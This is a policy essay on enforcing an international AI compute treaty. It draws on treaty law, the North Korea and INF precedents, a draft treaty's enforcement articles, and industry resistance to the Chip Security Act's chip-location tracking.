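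The standard of proof varies widely. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence before it finds a state responsible for something as grave as genocide, but in a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters it accepted that a victim may rely more on inference when another state controls the place where the evidence is. The nuclear agency requires much less proof. Under its standard inspection agreement, the Board can report a country to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, so in practice the country then has to clear itself.

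A compute agreement could copy that standard for declared data centres. If an operator could not account for enough chip-hours to complete a forbidden run, the host country would be at fault, and nobody would have to prove what the chips had been doing. The standard is little help with hidden compute, because inspectors cannot ask for the logs of a building that may not be a data centre. The accuser then needs positive evidence, and how much depends on the response being considered. Suppose the other parties think there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, and then find satellite and electricity data that are ten times as likely if it is cheating as if it isn't. The chance rises to about 34%, which is a good reason to demand an inspection but not to bomb a building. Raising it to 95% would take data about 360 times as likely if the country is cheating.

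### What the law allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a material breach as repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A training run well above the agreed compute limit would almost certainly qualify, while a late report about a few chips probably would not. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may respond to a material breach by suspending or ending it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. Any one of them may also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as it usually does in disarmament. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

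Suspending the agreement under Article 60 releases the injured state from its obligations but doesn't make the violator comply. How well the threat of suspension deters cheating therefore depends on what the injured state could do once released. If China cheated, the United States could resume training with far more chips than China has, which Beijing would have reason to fear. China could also resume training if the United States cheated, but it would be starting from behind. Article 60 therefore deters the country with less compute more than the country with the most.

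A state can also take countermeasures, which means breaking an obligation it owes the violator in order to make the violator comply. China might, for instance, withhold trade benefits it had promised the United States. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, must stop when the violator complies, and may not involve force. A state that responds to a breach that didn't happen, or hasn't happened yet, becomes a violator itself. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had unlawfully ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, because it did so months before Czechoslovakia diverted the river. A government that renounced a compute agreement because a rival seemed about to start a forbidden run could be found to have acted unlawfully for the same reason.

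Refusing to sell chips is legally much simpler. A state that has not promised to supply them may generally stop, and trade agreements usually have exceptions for national security. Lawyers call such a refusal retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, so the state doesn't have to prove that the other side broke the agreement.

Courts can help only if both sides have consented to their jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting rebels and mining harbours, and the People's Republic of China has never given such consent. A compute treaty could include its own consent clause, but the losing state could still ignore the judgment. The Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The Court can issue urgent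 orders within weeks, but states can ignore those too. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine applied, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia continued it.

The Security Council is the only body that can impose binding sanctions or authorise force against any country. It needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so the United States and China could each block any penalty against itself. Agreement looks unlikely for now even when no permanent member is accused. According to an opinion column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council in autumn 2026 that his government rejected any centralised international control of AI.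 The column also reports that 20 countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, and that neither the United States nor China signed the call.

Finally, a state suspected of breaking the agreement can withdraw from it. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six months in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state remains responsible for earlier violations but can lawfully do what the treaty prohibited.

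### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The nuclear agency asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

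In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and on 10 January 2003 announced its withdrawal again, this time effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period. The other parties have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid.

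The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea has tested five more bombs since, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violation 14 years before its first nuclear test, even though they had access to only part of the programme. Enforcement made the country poorer but did not stop it from getting the bomb. A deal did halt plutonium production for years, and North Korea accepted it because it wanted the benefits offered in return.

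Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. They are a precedent, but their legal authority came from the UN Charter, which bound North Korea whether or not it was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States or China left a compute agreement, it could veto similar sanctions against itself in the Security Council.

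### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer parallel because both parties were permanent members of the UN Security Council. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

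In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American officials later said the tests had begun in 2008. The evidence came from American intelligence, which the United States mostly kept secret. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but claimed its range was just under the treaty's limit. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including missile launchers in Romania. The treaty's commission for such disputes could act only if both sides agreed, and it met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. NATO's members did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018.

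In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing a material breach by Russia, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia kept the missile that had caused the dispute, and in 2025 it dropped its self-declared moratorium on deploying missiles of the kind the treaty had banned.

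American intelligence found the violation without inspectors in Russia, and US allies eventually accepted the finding. The legal remedy released the United States from the treaty, as designed, but did not remove any Russian missiles. Leaving the treaty also suited those in Washington who wanted to match China's missiles, which it had never covered. Even a true accusation of cheating can serve the accuser's other interests, so other governments have reason to ask for the evidence.

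### The enforcement articles of a draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is unusual because it covers everything from the first complaint to military action. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, runs the agreement with help from a technical body. The table lists what each measure provides separately from what would make it effective.

| Measure | What the draft provides | What it rests on |
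|---|---|---|
| Dispute procedure (Article XI) | The accused acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains within 5 days; the Council can then demand more monitoring, surrender of hardware or sanctions | Law, with American and Chinese agreement |
| Challenge inspection (Article X) | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year per country | Law, with American and Chinese agreement |
| Shutdown (Article VII) | Chips go off if inspectors cannot verify their use | Law, and physical control of the site |
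| Denial of chips (Article VI) | Outsiders normally get no AI chips or equipment to make them | Power over the supply chain |
| Protective Actions (Article XII) | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort | Military power, with a doubtful legal basis |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of chip clusters before leaving | Law at first, then power |

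The measures that rest on law fail when the accused state is the United States or China, because either can block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it broke the agreement. The Council takes all its active decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the most important rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused country has no vote. Copying that rule would be a considerable improvement, but the Council would also need more members, because with only two the accuser would decide alone.

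The draft is much more permissive about force. A party may take Protective Actions on its own initiative when there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing artificial superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in violation of the main articles. The Council reviews the action but can object only by consensus. The standard of evidence is hardly different from the "credible information" required for a challenge inspection, and the draft defines neither term. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser has to show only that such a run took place. The action must still be necessary and proportionate, but a run just above 10^24 FLOP could start the process even though it may endanger nobody.

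MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says it acknowledges a right of states to carry out such operations, but whether states have that right is debatable. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far in advance of an attack a state may act. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Parties to the draft would promise not to treat justified Protective Actions as aggression, but the Charter prevails over other treaties, and the promise would not bind states outside the agreement.

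Scher and colleagues give three examples of force: the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All three targeted countries without nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so neither is likely to bomb a data centre in the other's territory because the draft permits it.

### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not accepted it, so a non-party that trained a huge model would not be breaking the agreement. The draft would instead limit non-parties' access to chips and the equipment to make them. Parties would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would need the technical body's authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, so these restrictions would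 cover many chips used for purposes other than AI. Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though the draft's commentary suggests that parties could end that too.

The draft's most effective enforcement measure is probably to supply chips to countries that join and withhold them from those that don't. This is mostly lawful. It depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, but many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with nuclear inspections.

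Denial is less useful against the two main parties. American export controls already keep the best chips from China, so Washington cannot threaten to cut them off. The draft would change this by presuming approval for chip sales between parties, which would give China a supply it could lose. But the threat would weaken as Chinese factories improved, and a supply large enough for its loss to matter would also leave China with a stockpile if it decided to leave the agreement. The draft therefore lets the Council cap chip production and requires the Council's consensus for sales of manufacturing equipment.

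Denial against the United States would depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which rely on American protection. China has its own leverage, as it showed when it restricted rare-earth exports during the 2025 trade dispute, and it could use that leverage without a treaty.

The withdrawal article has the same problem. A departing state has to move its chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Council approves, or disable them, before its 12 months are up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they found. A government that leaves because it believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to give up the hardware it left to use. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options that they left out, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless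 several countries keep renewing their licences. With either option, a departing state could lose the use of its chips without anyone having to win an argument or fight a war. But both have to be in place before a dispute begins, and the hardware for them is not ready.

### Whether a response can arrive in time

Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days because they hope parties will wait for a ruling before using force. Even so, a complaint, a full explanation and an inspection could take six days, assuming the Council approved the inspection at once. The table shows how many H100s could complete a forbidden run in the time each response takes, at the same chip speed as the earlier calculations.

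| Response | Time | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and inspection under the draft | 6 days | 4,800 | 4.8 million |
| Vienna Convention's usual notice before suspending or ending a treaty | 3 months | 320 | 320,000 |
| Withdrawal notice under the draft | 12 months | 80 | 80,000 |
| Nicaragua's case, from filing to judgment | 27 months | 36 | 36,000 |
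| North Korea's second withdrawal to first UN sanctions | 45 months | 21 | 21,000 |
| Public INF accusation to the end of the treaty | 60 months | 16 | 16,000 |

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in about three days, before the accused government has to explain itself. With the faster chips that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about 28 hours, less than the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging the complaint. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, even Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need almost four weeks. That is long enough for an inspection, and possibly for an emergency suspension of the treaty, but much too short for sanctions of the kind North Korea faced.

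Once a training run has ended, the violator has the model and can copy it, so a later response cannot undo the run. Later penalties may still deter the next violation, or limit the chips available to run the model for millions of users. Stopping the run itself requires an automatic or nearly automatic response, such as the draft's rule that chips be shut off when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. The operator then loses its computing before it can argue its case, which reverses the usual order. This works only at declared sites, and only while the host government does not interfere with the shutoff.

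If danger begins only at 10^27 FLOP, a low limit gives the other parties more time to respond, because a violator caught after a run of 10^24 FLOP has done only a thousandth of the computing needed to reach that level.

### Whether an agreement needs compulsory remedies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an unenforceable agreement would be worse than none. They expect courts and the rule of law to make American companies comply, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same chips can be used to draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

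They are right that no court could make China comply, but they overstate how firmly American law would hold the United States to a treaty, since Congress can override one and a president can leave one. The United States left the INF Treaty within six months of deciding that Russia's violation outweighed the benefits. The risk to the United States in honouring a compute agreement is the lead a rival could gain by cheating before Washington found out and caught up. The argument about phishing is also weaker against a limit on training than against a limit on uses, because inspectors can count chips and measure power without knowing what a model is for.

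War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a more modest bargain that would need no compulsory remedy. The United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This would give both sides early warning, but neither would have to limit its AI development. If one of them concealed a run, the other could speed up its own work without anyone's permission.

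Whether either kind of agreement can survive on reciprocity depends on what cheating is worth. Let G be the value of the lead a state could gain by cheating, L what it would lose if the agreement collapsed, and p the chance that the others find out. If the cheat keeps its lead even when caught, cheating pays when

G > p × L

If a breach has a 50% chance of being detected, the agreement has to be worth more than twice as much to each party as the lead it could gain by breaking it. Better verification raises the chance of detection, and trade in chips raises the value of the agreement. But if a government believes that a short lead in AI would become permanent dominance, the lead is worth so much to it that neither will be enough. War on the Rocks concedes that the bargain is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to last, and that a leader that expected a decisive advantage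 would have no reason to join. Warning of a breach is also worth less to a country without the chips to catch up.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which gives some support to pessimists. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, because both sides kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets.

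The Soviet Union also once reversed a violation although nobody could force it to. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites, and the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until it was gone. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government had the radar dismantled. Moscow gave way because it wanted the new treaty more than the radar. This took six years, during which the unfinished radar could do no harm, whereas an AI model is ready to use as soon as its training ends.

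## Why companies resist, and when their resistance gives way

Governments would sign a compute agreement, but companies would do most of what it requires. They write the chips' software and employ the engineers who would have to explain the logs to an inspector. A company that dislikes a measure can lobby against the implementing law, ask for exemptions, sue, or comply slowly. Negotiators therefore need to know what companies object to, and whether they would still object if their incentives changed.

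### What monitoring would cost, and who would pay

A company may be right about the direct cost of monitoring but wrong that monitoring would reduce its sales or expose its secrets, so each objection needs its own evidence.

The direct costs are equipment, staff time, audits and any computing lost while inspectors work. A trial at a working data centre could measure all of them. Suppose an operator rents out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. Closing the site for a day would cost $480,000. Monitoring software that slowed every chip by 1% would cost about $1.75 million a year, more than three one-day closures. Checking where chips are should be much cheaper. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost at most $1 million over several years, which is about two days' rent from that one data centre.

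A chip company loses sales if buyers fear that a monitored chip will spy on them or shut down when the US government orders it. Surveys are weak evidence of lost sales, because a buyer gives up nothing by saying it is worried. Comparing orders from customers who have to accept monitoring with orders from similar customers who don't would be better evidence. Even that comparison could miss this effect during a chip shortage, when buyers who distrust the product have no other supplier.

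Sales that the law already forbids should not count as a loss if tracking prevents them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. A chip designer usually gets paid for a chip even if it is later smuggled. According to Infobae, Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. If so, Nvidia would lose few of these sales to tracking.

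The exposure of secrets is the hardest cost to measure. To test for it, a company could give a team acting as an adversary the same data that inspectors would receive and see what the team could work out. Even a rough address might show where a cloud company is expanding before it announces the site, but the largest losses would come from monitoring methods that put model weights at risk. If monitoring added 0.1% a year to the chance of losing a model worth $5 billion, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, more than the cost of ten one-day closures of the data centre above. The 0.1% is invented, and a credible figure would be hard to get because companies rarely publicise thefts and may not notice them.

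These costs fall on different companies.

| Company | Direct cost | Business it could lose | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia | Engineering and customer support | Buyers who distrust monitored chips | Chip designs, customer lists |
| Foundries, such as TSMC | Tracking each chip, and idle plants if the parties halt production | Orders from chip designers | Manufacturing processes |
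| Cloud providers | Audits, sensors and downtime | Customers who want no monitoring | Customers' identities and work, expansion plans |
| AI developers | Record-keeping, repeated runs and delays | Products they may no longer train | Weights, code, data and research plans |

Other companies would gain from mandatory checks on exported chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology backed such checks in June 2026. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues for the same law, and GeoComply sells location checks. Tracking companies have as much at stake in claiming that tracking works as chip companies have in denying it. Auditors would also get more work, and chip designers might gain too if, as Baker and colleagues suggest, reliable checks replaced bans on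 whole countries.

### The Chip Security Act

The best documented case of companies resisting such a measure is their opposition to the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would make the Commerce Department require proof that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to countries such as China. No foreign government has to agree to the bill, and no international body would check compliance.

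Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 9 May 2025, and four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, followed with their own version on 15 May (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025)). Its sponsors said the technology already existed. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* gave this claim some support, citing two sources who said Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security.

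Legislators began to soften the bill early. A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee requires chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which makes it easier to use methods outside the chip. It also gives the government a year instead of 180 days to set up the duty to report diverted chips.

Meanwhile the industry was fighting a related bill, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) expressed "serious concerns" about it in a letter to congressional leaders. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, Nvidia led the successful lobbying to remove it from the annual defence act, with White House backing. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Even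 if that is right, the spending is weak evidence of what the bill would have cost Nvidia. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the China region, so $5 million is about five hours' worth of those sales, and Nvidia could afford to spend that much to avoid even a small or unlikely cost.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It also raised two business objections, that the features were costly and that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill anyway on 26 March.

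The next public estimate of the cost was the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It projected that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees and $12 million over about five years. It put the cost of the bill's mandate on private companies below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law counts such a mandate as large. The private-sector figure covers only requests for information from companies that do not need an export licence. The checks would mostly be conditions of a licence, which federal law does not treat as mandates. The estimate therefore leaves out the main cost to chip designers, so neither side can use it to settle the argument.

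By June, the bill asked for less than its opponents often implied. The text that its House sponsor offered as an addition to the defence act, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts several kinds of proof:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the government considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
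- a location check by software, using timed replies
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds convincing

The Department would have a year to issue the final rules. The bill does not direct it to require an off-switch, changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that stops chips from working outside an approved area. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chips. The Department could waive the rules if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

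A lawmaker's account cast further doubt on the industry's public position. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the measures feasible. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weaker evidence than a document would be.

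On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make some AI cloud companies outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. According to CBS News, the tool verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and created a chief compliance officer post. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia did not say how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a customer who ignored it.

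On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the bill in the final defence act. His was the last approval it needed, according to people who spoke anonymously to Eastland. Both houses still had to pass the package. Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the bill's chances are good but not certain. As of November, the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

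### Telling a commercial objection from a technical one

Companies have good reason to describe a commercial problem as a technical one, because legislators can overrule a company that objects to losing sales but hesitate to require something impossible. "Infeasible" can mean that engineers cannot build a device at all, that they can build it only at a price nobody wants to pay, or that a determined smuggler could fool the device they build. The Semiconductor Industry Association did not make clear in its statement which of these it meant.

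One way to tell is to see what companies do when a feature benefits them. Google tracked its own chips, if Reuters's sources were right. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence, optional software that would let customers monitor their chips and estimate where they are. This is strong evidence that engineers can build a basic location check, but much weaker evidence that the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it, because customers who install software to manage their own chips have no reason to cheat.

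Another sign that an obstacle is not mainly technical is that a company gives way after its incentives change, even though the technology has barely changed. Nvidia's software was already available in March, but the politics changed a lot between then and the end of November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the authorities were investigating for possible chip smuggling. The Democrats won control of Congress, and sponsors from both parties pressed for three bills on chip exports. Nvidia announced its new requirement the day before Huang was due to answer questions from members of the House. The announcement came so soon after the scandal that it suggests engineering was not the main obstacle in March.

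Nvidia's position on remote access seems to have changed even faster. In November The Korea Times cited a report that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents of curbs on Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. By the end of the month Nvidia supported legislation to give the government's new rules on such access a firmer legal basis.

Nvidia's reversal does not prove the association wrong. The association speaks for many companies, some of which lack the resources to do what Nvidia can. It also objected specifically to on-chip mechanisms, whereas the June text would accept an ordinary audit. Nvidia's representatives could truthfully have told Foster that they could satisfy the bill even if they did not think every chip company could build secure tracking into its products.

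Scale can also create a real technical problem. Suppose a location check falsely flagged one chip in 10,000 each day. That would mean 10 false alarms a day among the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers, but 500 a day among five million exported chips, which would soon overwhelm the ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. A successful trial on a small fleet would therefore not show that the system could handle five million chips.

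The easiest way to settle such a dispute is to agree in advance on a test and a pass mark. A company with a technical objection should be able to say what result would satisfy it, such as a false-alarm rate below a certain level and six months in which a hostile team fails to deceive the technology. Trade associations instead wanted the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it became compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that this condition is circular, because the technology cannot pass a test at global scale until somebody deploys it. A gradual rollout would avoid the problem, and Nvidia's requirement could serve as the first stage if outsiders could see the results.

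Some of what looks like resistance may be neglect. After questioning Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in private on 2 December, Representative Gregory Meeks said the company "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls. Huang had named Teter, but Teter said he wasn't really in charge (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Huang said in prepared Senate testimony that Nvidia had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors. If the legislators are right, Nvidia would have had to make someone clearly responsible and assign enough staff before it could comply well with any monitoring rule, whatever its managers thought of the rule.

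### What location checks leave out

The measures that industry fought over for 18 months would meet only a small part of a compute agreement's needs. Location checks do not cover what a chip is computing, so a developer could carry out a forbidden training run at an approved address and pass every check.

The check is also accurate only to about 50 miles, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not an approved data centre from a warehouse in the same city. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the check reveals little while chips are in transit or storage, before anyone switches them on. If a chip stops replying, somebody has to find out whether it has been stolen, broken or disconnected. The check cannot switch off a chip found in the wrong country.

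Other methods fill some of these gaps but cost more. Avellar considers visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and warns that a video inspection can be staged, perhaps with AI-generated footage. According to Infobae, a September 2026 comparison by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also found timed replies to be the cheapest option. Avellar suggests using timed replies for all chips and sending inspectors only where something looks wrong. This makes sense, but it requires inspectors with the right to enter and a government agency that can afford them. Avellar expects the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for it.

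The largest gap is geographical. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to apply the rules to chips in the United States, where American companies keep much of the world's compute. China would have no reason to accept a treaty that checked exported chips but not the ones in the United States. The bill also does nothing about chips made and used in China.

It would still let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand that information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips. That record would be part of the chip register that several treaty proposals need. Keeping it would also give companies and officials practice with monitoring before a treaty depended on it.

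### Chemical companies and drug companies

Earlier arms control negotiations show that an industry's attitude depends heavily on what a treaty offers it. In the 1980s the main American trade group for chemical companies, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies opened plants for trial inspections before the text was final, and in 1989 industry representatives from many countries met government officials in Canberra and supported a ban. The negotiators added rules on confidential information and allowed managed access, which let a plant cover equipment unrelated to weapons.

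They also made it expensive to stay out. From 2000, the Convention barred parties from trading with non-parties in a group of chemicals with both civilian and weapons uses. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The association lobbied for the treaty and its inspections.

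The drug industry behaved differently when governments tried to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories and plants. The American drug companies' trade group, now called PhRMA, opposed routine visits because it feared they would put production methods and valuable microbe strains at risk. It was more willing to accept inspections prompted by a specific suspicion. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not improve verification and would endanger national security and confidential business information.

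Industry was only one cause of that failure. The Bush administration distrusted this kind of agreement, and American officials wanted to protect US biodefence research. The technical argument for inspection was also weaker than it had been for chemicals. A state can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and clean its equipment afterwards, so drug companies would have exposed their secrets for checks that might have found nothing. The companies also did not face a large loss of trade if their country stayed out of the protocol.

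Counting AI chips resembles accounting for chemicals, because inspectors can do it without learning a company's most valuable secrets. Rerunning part of a training run is more like inspecting a drug plant, because the inspector's equipment needs the code and weights that the company most wants to protect. Chip designers and cloud providers might therefore accept monitoring sooner than AI developers.

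A treaty could copy the trade rule that won over the chemical companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues already denies chips to most countries outside the agreement. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea applied such a rule, an American chip designer would have a strong reason to want the United States to join, because otherwise nobody could make its best chips. But AI companies would have much more to lose than the chemical companies did, even if inspections cost them nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned weapons that very few companies wanted to sell and left most of the industry's ordinary business alone, whereas a compute limit would restrict the growth of the AI industry's main business.

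### The best case for the companies

Companies object on security grounds as well as commercial ones. Any feature that lets an outsider check a chip also gives attackers something to exploit, and if every chip has the same feature, one flaw exposes them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could make American chips less secure and endanger the systems that run on them. Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government dropped it after a backlash over privacy and security.

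The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that a location check needs no new hardware, because it would use attestation features that recent chips already have, and that it cannot read what a chip is working on. This answers the Clipper comparison well, though software always brings some risk of its own. It is much less reassuring about the methods a treaty would need for checking declared compute. A network gateway, a sensor inside the rack or a cluster that reruns training work gets much closer to a company's secrets than a location check that times a chip's reply. Companies would have good reason to ask for independent security tests, a right to inspect the devices, and compensation if a leak occurred.

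Companies also fear, with some basis, that a modest requirement will grow. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require off-switches, although the Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text leaves the Department's other powers unchanged and requires it to study stronger mechanisms within two years. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. But the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that earlier proposals for off-switches and geographical locks stalled or lost most of their force after industry objected to the cost and the effect on foreign sales. Companies have been able to fight each step separately, and accepting location checks would not stop them from fighting the next one.

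The Action Fund also says location data would stay with the companies unless they found evidence of diversion. That does not fit the June text, which lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Such a record would be valuable to spies and competitors, and foreign customers may well want to know who else can see it.

The companies' main business argument concerns those customers. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspect American control over their AI systems. A buyer may willingly use software to track its own stock but distrust the same software when Washington requires it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that the bill could erode trust if badly designed.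 Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden access, which it denies providing.

Supporters reply that the alternatives damage trust too. If nobody can tell where chips go, the US government has to ban sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and bans push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The June text asks the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for chips with good security mechanisms. This could make monitoring a selling point, but companies cannot base sales forecasts on recommendations. A firm promise of easier licences for monitored chips would probably do more to win them over than another feasibility study.

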